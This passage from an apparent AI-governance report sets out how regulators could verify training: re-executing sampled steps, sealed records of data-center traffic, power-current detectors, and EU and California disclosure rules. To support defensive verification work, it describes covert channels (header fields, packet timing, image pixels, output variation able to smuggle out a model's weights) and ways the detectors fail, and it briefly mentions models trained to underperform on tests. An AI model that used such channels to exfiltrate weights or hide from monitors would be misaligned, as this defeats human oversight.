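The parts have worked separately, but nobody in this group has run them together on one reinforcement-learning run. The update schemes should in principle carry over, because an update computes the same kind of function whether a person or the policy wrote the batch, but their tolerances may not. When Sheng and colleagues repeated a whole reinforcement-learning run from its saved batches, tiny rounding differences compounded until the copy collapsed. A sampled check restarts from the developer's own checkpoint,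 so errors have only a few steps to grow. But because errors can compound this way, a stretch of 2,000 steps that is safe for supervised fine-tuning could be far too long for reinforcement learning.

Checking one step would still take much less computing than running it. In INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates. If chip time followed the same ratio, the original step would take 5.5 units, while a verifier would need 1 unit to repeat the update and at best 0.045 units to check the rollouts. That is about 19% of the original step, not counting environment replay. At that rate, checking 3% of the steps would take about 0.6% of the chip time of the run.

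### How many checks are enough

If a developer falsified a share f of the segments in a run and the verifier picks n segments at random, the chance that at least one falsified segment is among them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are falsified (f = 1%) and 300 randomly chosen segments are re-executed (n = 300), the chance of catching at least one falsified segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This hardly depends on the length of the run, so 300 checks work about as well for a million segments as for ten thousand. But if just one segment in a run of 10,000 is falsified, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it.

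| Falsified segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

A developer who falsifies one update can compute every later step correctly from the altered weights. Xia and colleagues point out that those later steps will pass the verifier's checks, and only a check that covers the false update will fail.

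Reinforcement learning adds another layer of sampling, because a verifier may check only some of the rollouts in each step. If a step contains 4,096 rollouts and the verifier checks the authorship of 41, it has a 1% chance of picking any particular one. If a developer replaced one rollout in one of 10,000 steps, a verifier that checked 300 steps would have a 3% chance of picking that step and a 1% chance of then picking that rollout, or 3 in 10,000 overall. Reading an answer takes much less compute than writing it, so the verifier would do better to check every rollout in each step it picks.

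The verifier can use signals recorded during training to choose which steps to re-execute. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how abruptly the loss changed and how far the weights moved, put about 80% of the checks on the most unusual 15% of steps, and spread the rest over the whole run. When a developer had quadrupled the learning rate at five of 200 steps, three of the five fell into the unusual group every time, and 19 checks gave the same 90% chance of checking at least one altered step as 74 random checks. But skipped updates mostly looked normal, and the method needed 92 checks for them in two of three runs.

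In another experiment, guided sampling cut the time for a full audit by 49% and 67% when learning rates had been changed, but raised it by 38% when updates had been skipped. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not know. The developer also writes the signals and could try to make them look smooth. A sensible verifier would choose a good share of the checks purely at random. It could also always check the final steps, since the last few batches can account for much of what a run achieved.

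A small chance of detection may be enough if the penalty is large. A developer who gains G by cheating and pays L if the verifier catches it expects to lose by cheating when

L > G · (1 − P) / P

The penalty has to exceed only about a twentieth of the gain at P = 95%, but 32 times the gain at P = 3%. Su and colleagues rely on this kind of incentive by having the company that does the training pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. A deposit can deter a contractor who wants to save on computing. It is much less useful against a government, or against a developer for whom a single altered step is worth more than any fine a court could collect.

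### What re-execution leaves unproved

Hardware noise forces the verifier to choose between two kinds of error. Requiring an exact match leaves no room for cheating, but it slows the developer's training, and the verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software. Small differences in software can have large effects. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a common option for speeding up the training code made their runs collapse in the later stages, probably because of one faulty routine, so they turned the option off for the whole run.

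A tolerance lets the verifier use other chips, but it also lets a dishonest developer deviate slightly at every step. Su and colleagues report that, in their tests, an opponent who knew the tolerance and stayed within it never succeeded in changing selected answers. Their work does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored memory. When they reused one tolerance with different data and chips, the check also rejected honest work, 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If these rates apply to each stretch checked, an honest audit of 300 stretches would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and a 96% chance at the worst. Verifiers should therefore examine a failed stretch more closely before alleging a violation.

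Outside responses are harder to check by re-execution. If the developer altered a web page before the policy read it, the hidden states, the score and the update would all match the altered text. The same is true of human ratings and answers from another company's model, so the verifier still needs a signature from whoever supplied the data.

Xia and colleagues state that a passed audit does not establish that the history was correct outside the stretches that the verifier checked, how much computing the developer used, or how good the model is. These checks also cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. A developer who trained ten models and declared the one with the most innocent record would pass every test, unless the verifier had independent evidence of the computing behind the other nine.

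## Recording what crosses the boundary of a data center

Re-execution tests only the records that a developer chose to make. A verifier could instead use a boundary record, which is a sealed record of everything that enters or leaves a data center. Because it covers all traffic, nobody has to decide in advance which traffic counts as a training signal. The developer keeps the contents while the verifier holds the seals, and the developer must explain any traffic that the verifier later picks.

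### From capture to challenge

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a recording device on every link between the data center and the outside world. Traffic on these links travels in packets, small blocks of data with a header that holds addresses and other delivery details.

1. Capture. Every packet passes through the device. In the usual layout, a gateway has already removed the internet encryption, so the device handles readable text.
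2. Scrub. Senders can choose the values of some header fields, and a developer could hide messages in them. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. The developer and the verifier each commit to a number, reveal it and combine the two, so neither controls the result.
3. Retime. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
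4. Hash. The device hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate optical fiber. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives the developer a copy. The developer can then confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the verifier.
5. Timestamp. Both parties note the time when the hash arrives.
6. Store. The verifier keeps the hashes. The developer keeps the full contents for as long as the agreement requires.
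7. Challenge. The verifier picks a hash, and the developer sends the matching contents to a separate secure facility. The facility repeats the declared computation, rebuilds the packets and hashes them again.

Suppose the device hashes 150 packets at a time, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the other. The next hash starts with the remaining 40. The developer has to keep an index of which answers went into which hash, so it can send both prompts when the verifier challenges the first hash.

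Random sampling is enough, as in re-execution. If the developer misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record. The more work the developer accounts for in this way, the less time its chips had for anything else.

The device is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the building, which it can do only if every wire passes through it. It cannot stop the work itself. The proposal leaves physical monitoring, such as checks for hidden radios, to others.

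### From a simulation to a working device

The proposal rests on a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, not on a hardware prototype. By the proposal's estimate, a data center with 100,000 chips, all answering customers at full speed, would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, which is roughly 8,200 times the simulated rate.

Existing equipment suggests that this gap can be closed. Engineers have already built devices that scrub headers on links of 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges use similar hardware to timestamp trades. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash around 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its capacity, according to the paper's calculations. The paper's estimate for a demonstration device is about the cost of employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

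The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. Over a year, the developer would have to store 1,260 petabytes of packet contents and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Putting more tokens in each packet could cut the volume by orders of magnitude.

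These figures describe a data center that serves customers. Training data would take up much less space. A 60-terabyte corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cross the boundary in 25 minutes at 40 gigabytes per second.

When applied to training, the design is weak because it does little about hidden messages that travel inward. A developer could conceal forbidden material in the pixels of a declared image, which would pass through the device unchanged and match its hash. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because its scores take up so little space. If someone outside hid one bit in each connection and made 1,000 connections per second, the 4.1 million bits of scores from Sheng and colleagues' mathematics run would arrive in 68 minutes. Scrubbing removes messages from the headers, but the paper leaves rewriting incoming images and prompts to future work.

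Outgoing answers can also carry hidden messages, because small hardware differences let a model's output vary slightly without failing the replay. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a developer who controlled every answer could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data center with 200,000 chips in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of this channel.

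### Layers of verification

Baker and colleagues place network recording among six layers of evidence: security features built into AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to detect violations on its own, so a developer would have to defeat all of them.

Baker and colleagues propose network taps inside the data center, between servers or even between individual chips, where they could capture rollouts that never leave the building. Tapping each chip would mean redesigning proprietary links that carry terabytes per second. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss more of the traffic. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples. Baker and colleagues say that verifying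 from those samples that the cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

They also warn that a cluster's training data may not all come from outside, since the cluster can generate synthetic data itself. A random data order cannot protect rollouts, so they suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help it fake a training record. To find undeclared computing, they would estimate the chips' total use from power and other readings and compare it with the declared work.

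*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the same month, July 2025, reaches similar conclusions. It describes two ways to produce commitments to a developer's data, code and weights. One uses security features that some AI chips already have, and the other uses network hardware that commits to all traffic. In both cases, the developer would later reveal the committed material inside a neutral data center that the parties had built and guarded together, much like Shavit's proposed sealed cluster. Inspections and continuous monitoring would guard against extra network hardware, and intelligence services would look for undeclared sites.

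Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. They expect that verifying rules for data centers could be possible within a few years, but acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of recording traffic at scale. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and consider whistleblower programs closer to ready. A year after both reports, the fingerprinting design had not yet been tested on hardware.

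### What each signal leaves at the boundary

| Signal | What crosses the boundary | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Live web pages | Every query and every page returned | The rollouts, to see how the policy used each page |
| Raters' scores | The answers sent out and the scores returned, unless the raters work inside | The raters' instructions and a replay of any reward-model training |
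| Calls to an outside teacher | The text sent and the probabilities returned | A signature from the provider, which alone holds the teacher's weights |
| Imported checkpoint | All the weights, once | The original developer's training record |
| Rollouts written inside | Nothing | Re-execution from the declared weights, prompts and seeds |
| Self-play | Nothing after the starting weights and software arrive | Re-execution of both the questions and the answers |
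| Simulator already inside | Nothing during the run | Re-execution with the recorded seeds and actions |

A boundary record works best for the signals in the upper rows, because it would also show a page or teacher that the developer left out of its own log. In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, for example, both the agent's questions to the outside chatbot and the replies would have crossed the boundary.

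The recorder captures none of the signals in the lower rows as they arise. A verifier can check them only by re-executing the declared computation, and checking a sample of steps requires checkpoints and rollouts from inside the building. The recorder could still help if the developer sent a hash of each batch out through it before updating the weights, since the recorder would timestamp each hash.

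Another way to read the traffic inside a data center is to put a trusted processor beside each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the two in a tamper-proof enclosure, so that the processor can read everything going to and from the chip. The processor could then sign claims about a rollout that passes between two chips in the same room. This would take much more engineering than a device at the edge of the building, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

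### Encryption, cached copies and earlier imports

If traffic stays encrypted until it reaches the chips, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the developer stores the keys so that a verification facility can decrypt the traffic later. An agreement would have to treat a lost key as a failure to account for the traffic. Otherwise, a developer could hide incriminating traffic by destroying the keys and claiming to have lost them.

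Even a verifier who can read the recorded traffic can't tell from it who wrote the content. In the usual layout, the developer's gateway decrypts a web page before the recorder captures it, and a dishonest developer could change the page in between. Moving the recorder in front of the gateway would not fully solve this, because the developer could fetch the page through its own computer elsewhere and rewrite it there. A boundary record shows what entered and when, but a verifier needs the publisher's signature to confirm the source.

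A cached page crosses the boundary only once, when the developer copies the collection of pages into the data center. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on cached pages, so a record of what crosses the boundary during such a run might show one large import and little else. The verifier would still need the rollouts to see which pages the policy read.

The record does not cover files that were already in the data center when recording began, which could include an old corpus, another model's weights or rollouts from an earlier run. The verifier could ask for an opening inventory with a hash of every file, but the developer could leave a file out.

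Baker and colleagues suggest a check that could expose some omissions. The verifier uploads enough data to fill most of a cluster's memory and asks for it back, which leaves little room for anything else. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would have 8 petabytes in total, which would take about 2.3 days to fill at 40 gigabytes per second. But a 60-terabyte corpus would fit in 0.75% of that memory, so filling 99% would leave room to hide it. The verifier would also have to fill, remove or inspect every storage drive in the building.

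### Telling training from serving

A chip that serves customers reads prompts (prefill) and writes answers token by token (decoding). Generating rollouts involves the same work, and in the INTELLECT-2 run it took about 82% of the computing for rollouts and updates combined. A judge or teacher model adds more of this work, mainly prefill, because scoring a finished answer mostly means reading it.

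A developer could even declare that its chips are serving customers, save the answers they generate, and train on them weeks later. The chips' activity while generating those answers would look the same as ordinary service, so a verifier looking for hidden training has to detect the weight updates.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether electrical measurements can do this. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a language model with 168 million weights. A detector learned the current patterns of prefill, decoding and idling, without any examples of model training, and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different.

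The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It ran continuously over one day's recordings and caught all 188 training episodes that alternated with serving, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Only about half an hour of that work was decoding, which produced no false alarms, but a sample that short is consistent with a true rate of up to about six per hour.

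The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. The detector learns what declared work looks like from part of the reference, and the rest is used to set the alarm threshold.

| Reference | Hidden training detected | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decoding only | Every stretch of training that ran beside serving | Almost continuous while the chip idled |
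| Decoding only, with idling added when setting the threshold | None of the 188 episodes | None |
| Complete, with 90 seconds of training added when setting the threshold | No stretches in the hardest run to detect | Fewer flagged stretches than before |

The last two failures are dangerous because the detector seems to work normally. Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with training that closely resembles the declared work, because the altered detector in the bottom row still flagged ordinary training. The verifier would also need to watch the developer make the reference recordings.

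Kimpson summarises two other 2026 studies that trained classifiers on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy from measurements of current on types of model that their classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using the chips' own activity readings. When an operator used a diluted form of LoRA training that the classifiers had not learned from, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with another test that flags each update. Kimpson's recordings do not include training disguised this way.

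They do not include reinforcement learning either, and his results suggest a difficulty with it. A developer that declares a reinforcement-learning run must put its updates in the reference. The detector flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run when training made up 7% of the recordings it had learned from. An honest declaration could therefore cause the detector to miss other training on the same chips. A test that flags each update might let the verifier compare the number of updates with the number declared, but it would not show which data the updates used.

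An alarm also doesn't prove that training took place. Kimpson's detector stayed in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and it flagged training whose updates the software discarded. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues treat the distinction between training and serving as a supplement to other evidence, because it is too coarse to verify detailed rules.

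### Scale, secrecy and remote workers

Fast links and large drives make it possible to record one data center, but false alarms could be harder to manage. If every chip had its own probe and each probe raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips. Baker and colleagues would accept larger errors to use fewer sensors, perhaps one per rack of servers. That approach suits rules about very large training runs better than a search for one altered update.

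Developers may also worry that the hashes reveal their customers' conversations. A packet with only one token has about 200,000 possible contents, and a verifier could hash them all. The fingerprinting paper therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is even easier to guess, so the developer should hash it together with other traffic or an unpredictable number.

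The developer's stored copy contains every customer's words for as long as the agreement requires, which makes it a target for thieves and may break promises to delete data. A neutral data center protects the parts that a verifier challenges, but the developer must still store the rest. Petrie and colleagues' processors could reduce what a verifier has to see by reporting only a conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below a computing limit. Everyone would then have to trust the processors, so Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be fully open to inspection.

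Remote workers can make some training signals easier to record. A recorder at INTELLECT-2's central trainer would have captured the rollouts that outside contributors sent in but missed any generated on site. The record would not show which weights generated the rollouts, so the verifier would still need the hidden-state checks. Similarly, a recorder would capture commands an employee sends from home but miss those typed at a terminal inside the building.

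Undeclared remote sites are a harder problem. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split large training runs among small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so verification would have to cover small sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as violations require less computing, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

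Proponents reply that a verifier can track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that very few companies make the essential parts, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. This would not account for chips already sold. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but its catalogue of large data centers covers only 15% of the total, so a verifier may know who owns a chip without knowing where to put the recorder.

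## What a complete record leaves unknown, and how rules could be rewritten

Suppose the verifier overcomes every obstacle described so far. It has found all the data centers, its recorders have captured all the traffic, the developer has kept every rollout and score, and the history of the starting weights goes back to a random seed. A regulator might then use this record to argue that a model does not know something dangerous, such as how to break into a particular banking system:

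1. The record includes every input to training.
2. None of the inputs contained the prohibited knowledge.
3. The model therefore lacks that knowledge.

The conclusion follows only if a model can know nothing beyond what its inputs contained, and "contained" could mean two things. If it means that somebody wrote the knowledge down in one of the inputs, a verifier can check this by searching the record, but the model might still have worked the knowledge out during training. If it means that the knowledge follows from the inputs, the conclusion holds, because training is a computation on its inputs, but the verifier could confirm the second premise only by working out everything that follows from them. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer.

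### Knowledge that training produced

In October 2017, researchers at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard corner sequences and come to prefer some variations that professionals did not know.

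The inputs to that run were the rules, the code, the settings and the random seeds. The game results would add about 0.6 megabytes at one bit per game, though they follow from the rules and the moves. Someone who searched all this material would not have found the new variations.

A more recent DeepMind system, AlphaProof, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved completely. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations of the problem and trained on them until it found a proof, which took up to three days. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2025. The proofs were not in the training material, and a complete record of the run would have contained each one only from when the system wrote it.

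The Olympiad's organisers already had solutions, but training can also produce results that nobody had before. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treats the search for multiplication methods as a game, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2. The previous best, 49, came from a method published in 1969.

Even a static corpus can reveal things that none of its documents state. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a later clinical trial supported the idea. A model trained on both groups might make the same connection.

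### Where the argument from absence works

The argument is much stronger for facts that nobody could derive. Suppose a password is 16 random letters. There are about 4 × 10²² possibilities, so a program making a billion guesses a second for a year would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If the password appears nowhere in a complete record, the model almost certainly does not know it.

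A model is very unlikely to reproduce private addresses, unpublished novels or secret keys in detail without having encountered them, so a complete record would answer many questions about privacy and copyright. It would be much weaker evidence about theorems, game strategies or software flaws, which a model can find by trying things and learning what works.

Discoveries about the physical world fall in between. A program can propose a new molecule, but the program's inputs may not determine whether the molecule is toxic. Some of the untested predictions from the drug-discovery software with the reversed penalty may have been right, so a regulator could not treat them as harmless.

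### Screening what the model wrote

The regulator could respond by searching the rollouts as well as the inputs. In reinforcement learning, a discovery can change the weights only through a batch, so the policy must first write it down or act on it in some rollout. AlphaProof's proofs, for example, appeared in its rollouts. Sheng and colleagues rebuilt a policy's skill from its last few batches, which is further evidence that the text contains much of what training produced.

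The amount of text is manageable for a large developer. If software screened the 100 million rollouts of a run like Reflection's and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to review about 100,000 rollouts. At five minutes each, that would keep four reviewers busy for a year. If the run contained ten dangerous rollouts and the software caught nine, the reviewers would find about one for every 11,000 false alarms, so they would also need to stay attentive enough to recognize it.

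Dangerous knowledge is harder to recognize when it is new. Software can match text against a list of known hazards, and a trained classifier can often catch variations on them, but neither can reliably judge a method unlike any of its examples. A Go professional reading AlphaGo Zero's early games would have seen legal but odd moves, and only the results of many more games showed which were good.

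Screening works best where testing is easy. If a rollout contains a program that might break into a system, the verifier can run it against a copy of that system. Testing a chemical recipe may require a laboratory and may itself be dangerous or illegal. A skill can also build up over thousands of rollouts, none of which looks alarming on its own. Reuel and colleagues list identifying problematic data and attributing a model's behaviour to its data among the field's open problems.

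If the developer screens each batch before the update, it can drop a dangerous rollout, but its chips may sit idle during the screening. If it screens afterward and finds one, it may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there.

### Limiting tasks and computing

Another response is to make dangerous discoveries unlikely. A search needs attempts and feedback, so a developer that trains only on narrow tasks with a small computing budget is less likely to find anything dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their proposed processors could verify that nobody had ever trained a model above some limit on a given set of chips. The processors could also confirm that a developer used a safer training technique, or stop riskier kinds of training at a low limit.

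What a search can find depends on the reward as well as the amount of computing. Suppose the 16-letter password from before is hidden inside an environment's grading program. If the program reports only whether the whole guess is right, the search is hopeless. If it confirms each correct letter, the policy needs at most 16 × 26 = 416 tries. This small change in the reward turns failure into certain success with nearly the same computing budget. The record would at least contain the password, inside the grading program. If the policy were searching for a software flaw instead, the feedback could be just as helpful even though nobody had written the flaw down.

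Starting weights also weaken the limit, because a small run can build on a model that took a thousand times as much computing to train. The rise in Reflection's web-search score before any web-search training suggests that training on narrow tasks doesn't guarantee narrow skills. Petrie and colleagues say that listing every concerning capability in advance would probably be difficult. A regulator would therefore have to approve a list of permitted tasks, and a short list would rule out much of the training that makes general models useful.

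As a supplement, they propose requiring capability tests during training and stopping the run if a score crosses a threshold. This measures the model's abilities directly instead of inferring them from its training history. But they consider testing a model that someone has trained to underperform a very difficult open problem. A complete record would help here, since it would include the rollouts and rewards used to train the model to fail the tests.

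### Judging the purpose of training

A regulator could also base its rules on what the developer was training the model to do, instead of on what the model knows. Criminal law sometimes works this way. In England it is legal to carry a crowbar, but carrying one to use in a burglary is an offence under the Theft Act 1968. The reward function is unusually good evidence of purpose because it defines what the training strengthens. A developer can hide a dangerous aim behind harmless documents, but to use rewards to train a model to break into banks, it has to reward the model for doing that.

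That evidence is strongest for narrow rewards, and most training has purposes too general to judge this way. A reward for passing hidden software tests makes a model better at reading code closely, which also helps it find security holes. A company that sells security testing may reward successful break-ins so that its customers can fix the flaws. Its reward function could be identical to a criminal's, and the regulator would need contracts, emails or interviews to tell the company from the criminal.

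Training also produces behaviour that nobody intended, such as the mentions of goblins that spread from OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" style. A rule about purpose would not cover such accidents, but it could deter deliberate misconduct, and a regulator would have far fewer reward functions to read than rollouts. It therefore seems the best of the three as a first check, though a harmless purpose doesn't show that the finished model lacks a dangerous skill.

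### The European template and documentation form

Current rules mostly cover the documents used in training, the part of the record that these arguments don't affect. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form and applies to all stages from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, so it covers more than a log that ends with pretraining.

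The most detailed section covers scraped websites. A developer must describe its crawlers and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers report the total amount of text in one of only three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. They may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate.

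The developer must also disclose some of the signals that come from outside a static corpus. The section on synthetic data covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. There, the developer must name any teacher or judge model already on the market and describe the others, including its own unreleased models. Under "other sources", it must describe in prose the labels it commissioned from people and the human-generated data it used in reinforcement learning. In a separate section, it must say whether it trained on users' conversations.

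The template's synthetic-data section covers training on the outputs of "another AI model". A policy that learns from its own rollouts does not clearly fit there, although a developer could describe the rollouts under other sources. The template has no field for environments or reward functions.

It is also unclear whether the Commission's notice covers web pages read during reinforcement learning. The notice exempts material that a model uses in operation, unless the model "actively learns" from it. A developer might argue that a masked page is never a training target, while a regulator could reply that the page still affects the update. Even if such pages are covered, they are unlikely to appear by name. The 64,000 searches reported for *ZeroSearch*, at 2,000 tokens each, would add 128 million tokens, or about 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token crawl, which would hardly change the list of largest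 domains.

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a *Model Documentation Form*, which covers training in more detail. One field covers the main stages of training and what the developer designed the model to optimise for, with a recommended length of 400 words. Another covers data annotation methods and the models that generated synthetic data, in about 300 words. A developer with a million reinforcement-learning tasks could complete both fields properly without identifying any of them.

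Regulators see the form only if the EU's AI Office requests it, and the office may request only the items they need. Companies that build products on the model automatically receive some of the information, including the names of any parent models. They do not receive the description of the training process or the evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the weights.

### California's training-data law

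California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of them, including the sources of the data, the collection dates, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the law covers systems released as far back as January 2022.

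The statute also lists synthetic data generation as a topic, defining it as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits a file of imitation customer records better than it fits a policy's attempts to repair software, so a developer could reasonably doubt whether rollouts count.

| Signal | EU template | Documentation form | AB 2013 |
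|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model writes | No clear place, except under other sources | Methods for generating synthetic data | Use of synthetic data generation, as the statute defines it |
| Environments and reward functions | No field | A general description of what the developer optimised for | No topic |
| Live web pages | Largest domains only, if the pages count as training content | A box for web crawling and a description of collection methods | Sources and dates, if the pages count as a dataset |
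| Human feedback | A narrative description | Methods for annotating data | Only as a dataset |
| Judges and teachers | Names of models on the market and a description of others | Models that generated synthetic data | No names required |
| Starting weights | Names of parent models on the EU market | Names and versions of parent models on the market | No topic |

None of these texts includes the kind of check re-execution would provide. The AI Office can verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the European Commission says the Office will not check whether particular works were used. AB 2013 sets no verification procedure and no penalty of its own.

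### Who counts as the developer of a modified model

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) suggests that a company becomes the legal provider of a modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. It must summarise the new data, name the parent model and link to the parent's summary if one exists. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold and the guidelines are not legally binding.

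The company that added 0.1 trillion tokens to a model pretrained on 15 trillion is far below the threshold, so it would not have to provide a summary.

The same training would make the company a provider if it could neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original developer used. In that case, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or about 3.3 × 10²², and the company used about 4.2 × 10²² to train its 70-billion-weight model. A company that knew less about its parent model would therefore have more to disclose. This is a sensible incentive to ask questions, though the Commission probably did not design the rule for that purpose.

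Cursor would probably have crossed the threshold with Composer 2, because it used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used on the base model. For some models, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to updates. If rollouts were excluded and took 82% of Cursor's computing, as they did in INTELLECT-2, the rest would still be more than half of the base model's total. If Cursor crossed the threshold and offered the model in the EU, the template would have required it to name Kimi K2.5.

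The guidelines come closest to requiring a record of rollouts in their rules for measuring computation for the largest models. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100, as well as that behind any merged or inherited weights. But it may leave out the training of teachers, reward models and other auxiliary models. A regulator could therefore learn how much computation went into the rollouts but nothing about their contents.

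### Enforcement and litigation so far

Compliance began slowly. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organizations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and graded all five documents against 242 questions.

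The best summary, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's scored 33%. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 did well overall but got only 60% for transparency on synthetic and other data, partly because it put information about the models that generated the data in the wrong field. Hugging Face had also modified an earlier model and gave no details of it. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the law required those details, since the earlier model probably came out before the rules applied.

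The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the Office. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

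Outsiders have limited ways to prompt an investigation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A novelist who finds that a company has published no summary therefore can't use the tool. A business that builds on the model can complain through a separate channel. People who work with the developer can report anonymously, and they are also the most likely to know about an unlisted environment or a mislabelled judge.

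In California, xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect. The company claims that details of its training data are trade secrets. PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The case went to appeal. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in 2026 and says on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

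The lawsuit concerns a summary that would fit on a few web pages. A rule requiring developers to publish their reward functions would almost certainly meet stronger resistance, so any redrafted rule has to separate what the public sees from what a verifier can inspect.

### A draft for experience as well as documents

The following draft uses records that developers could already keep.

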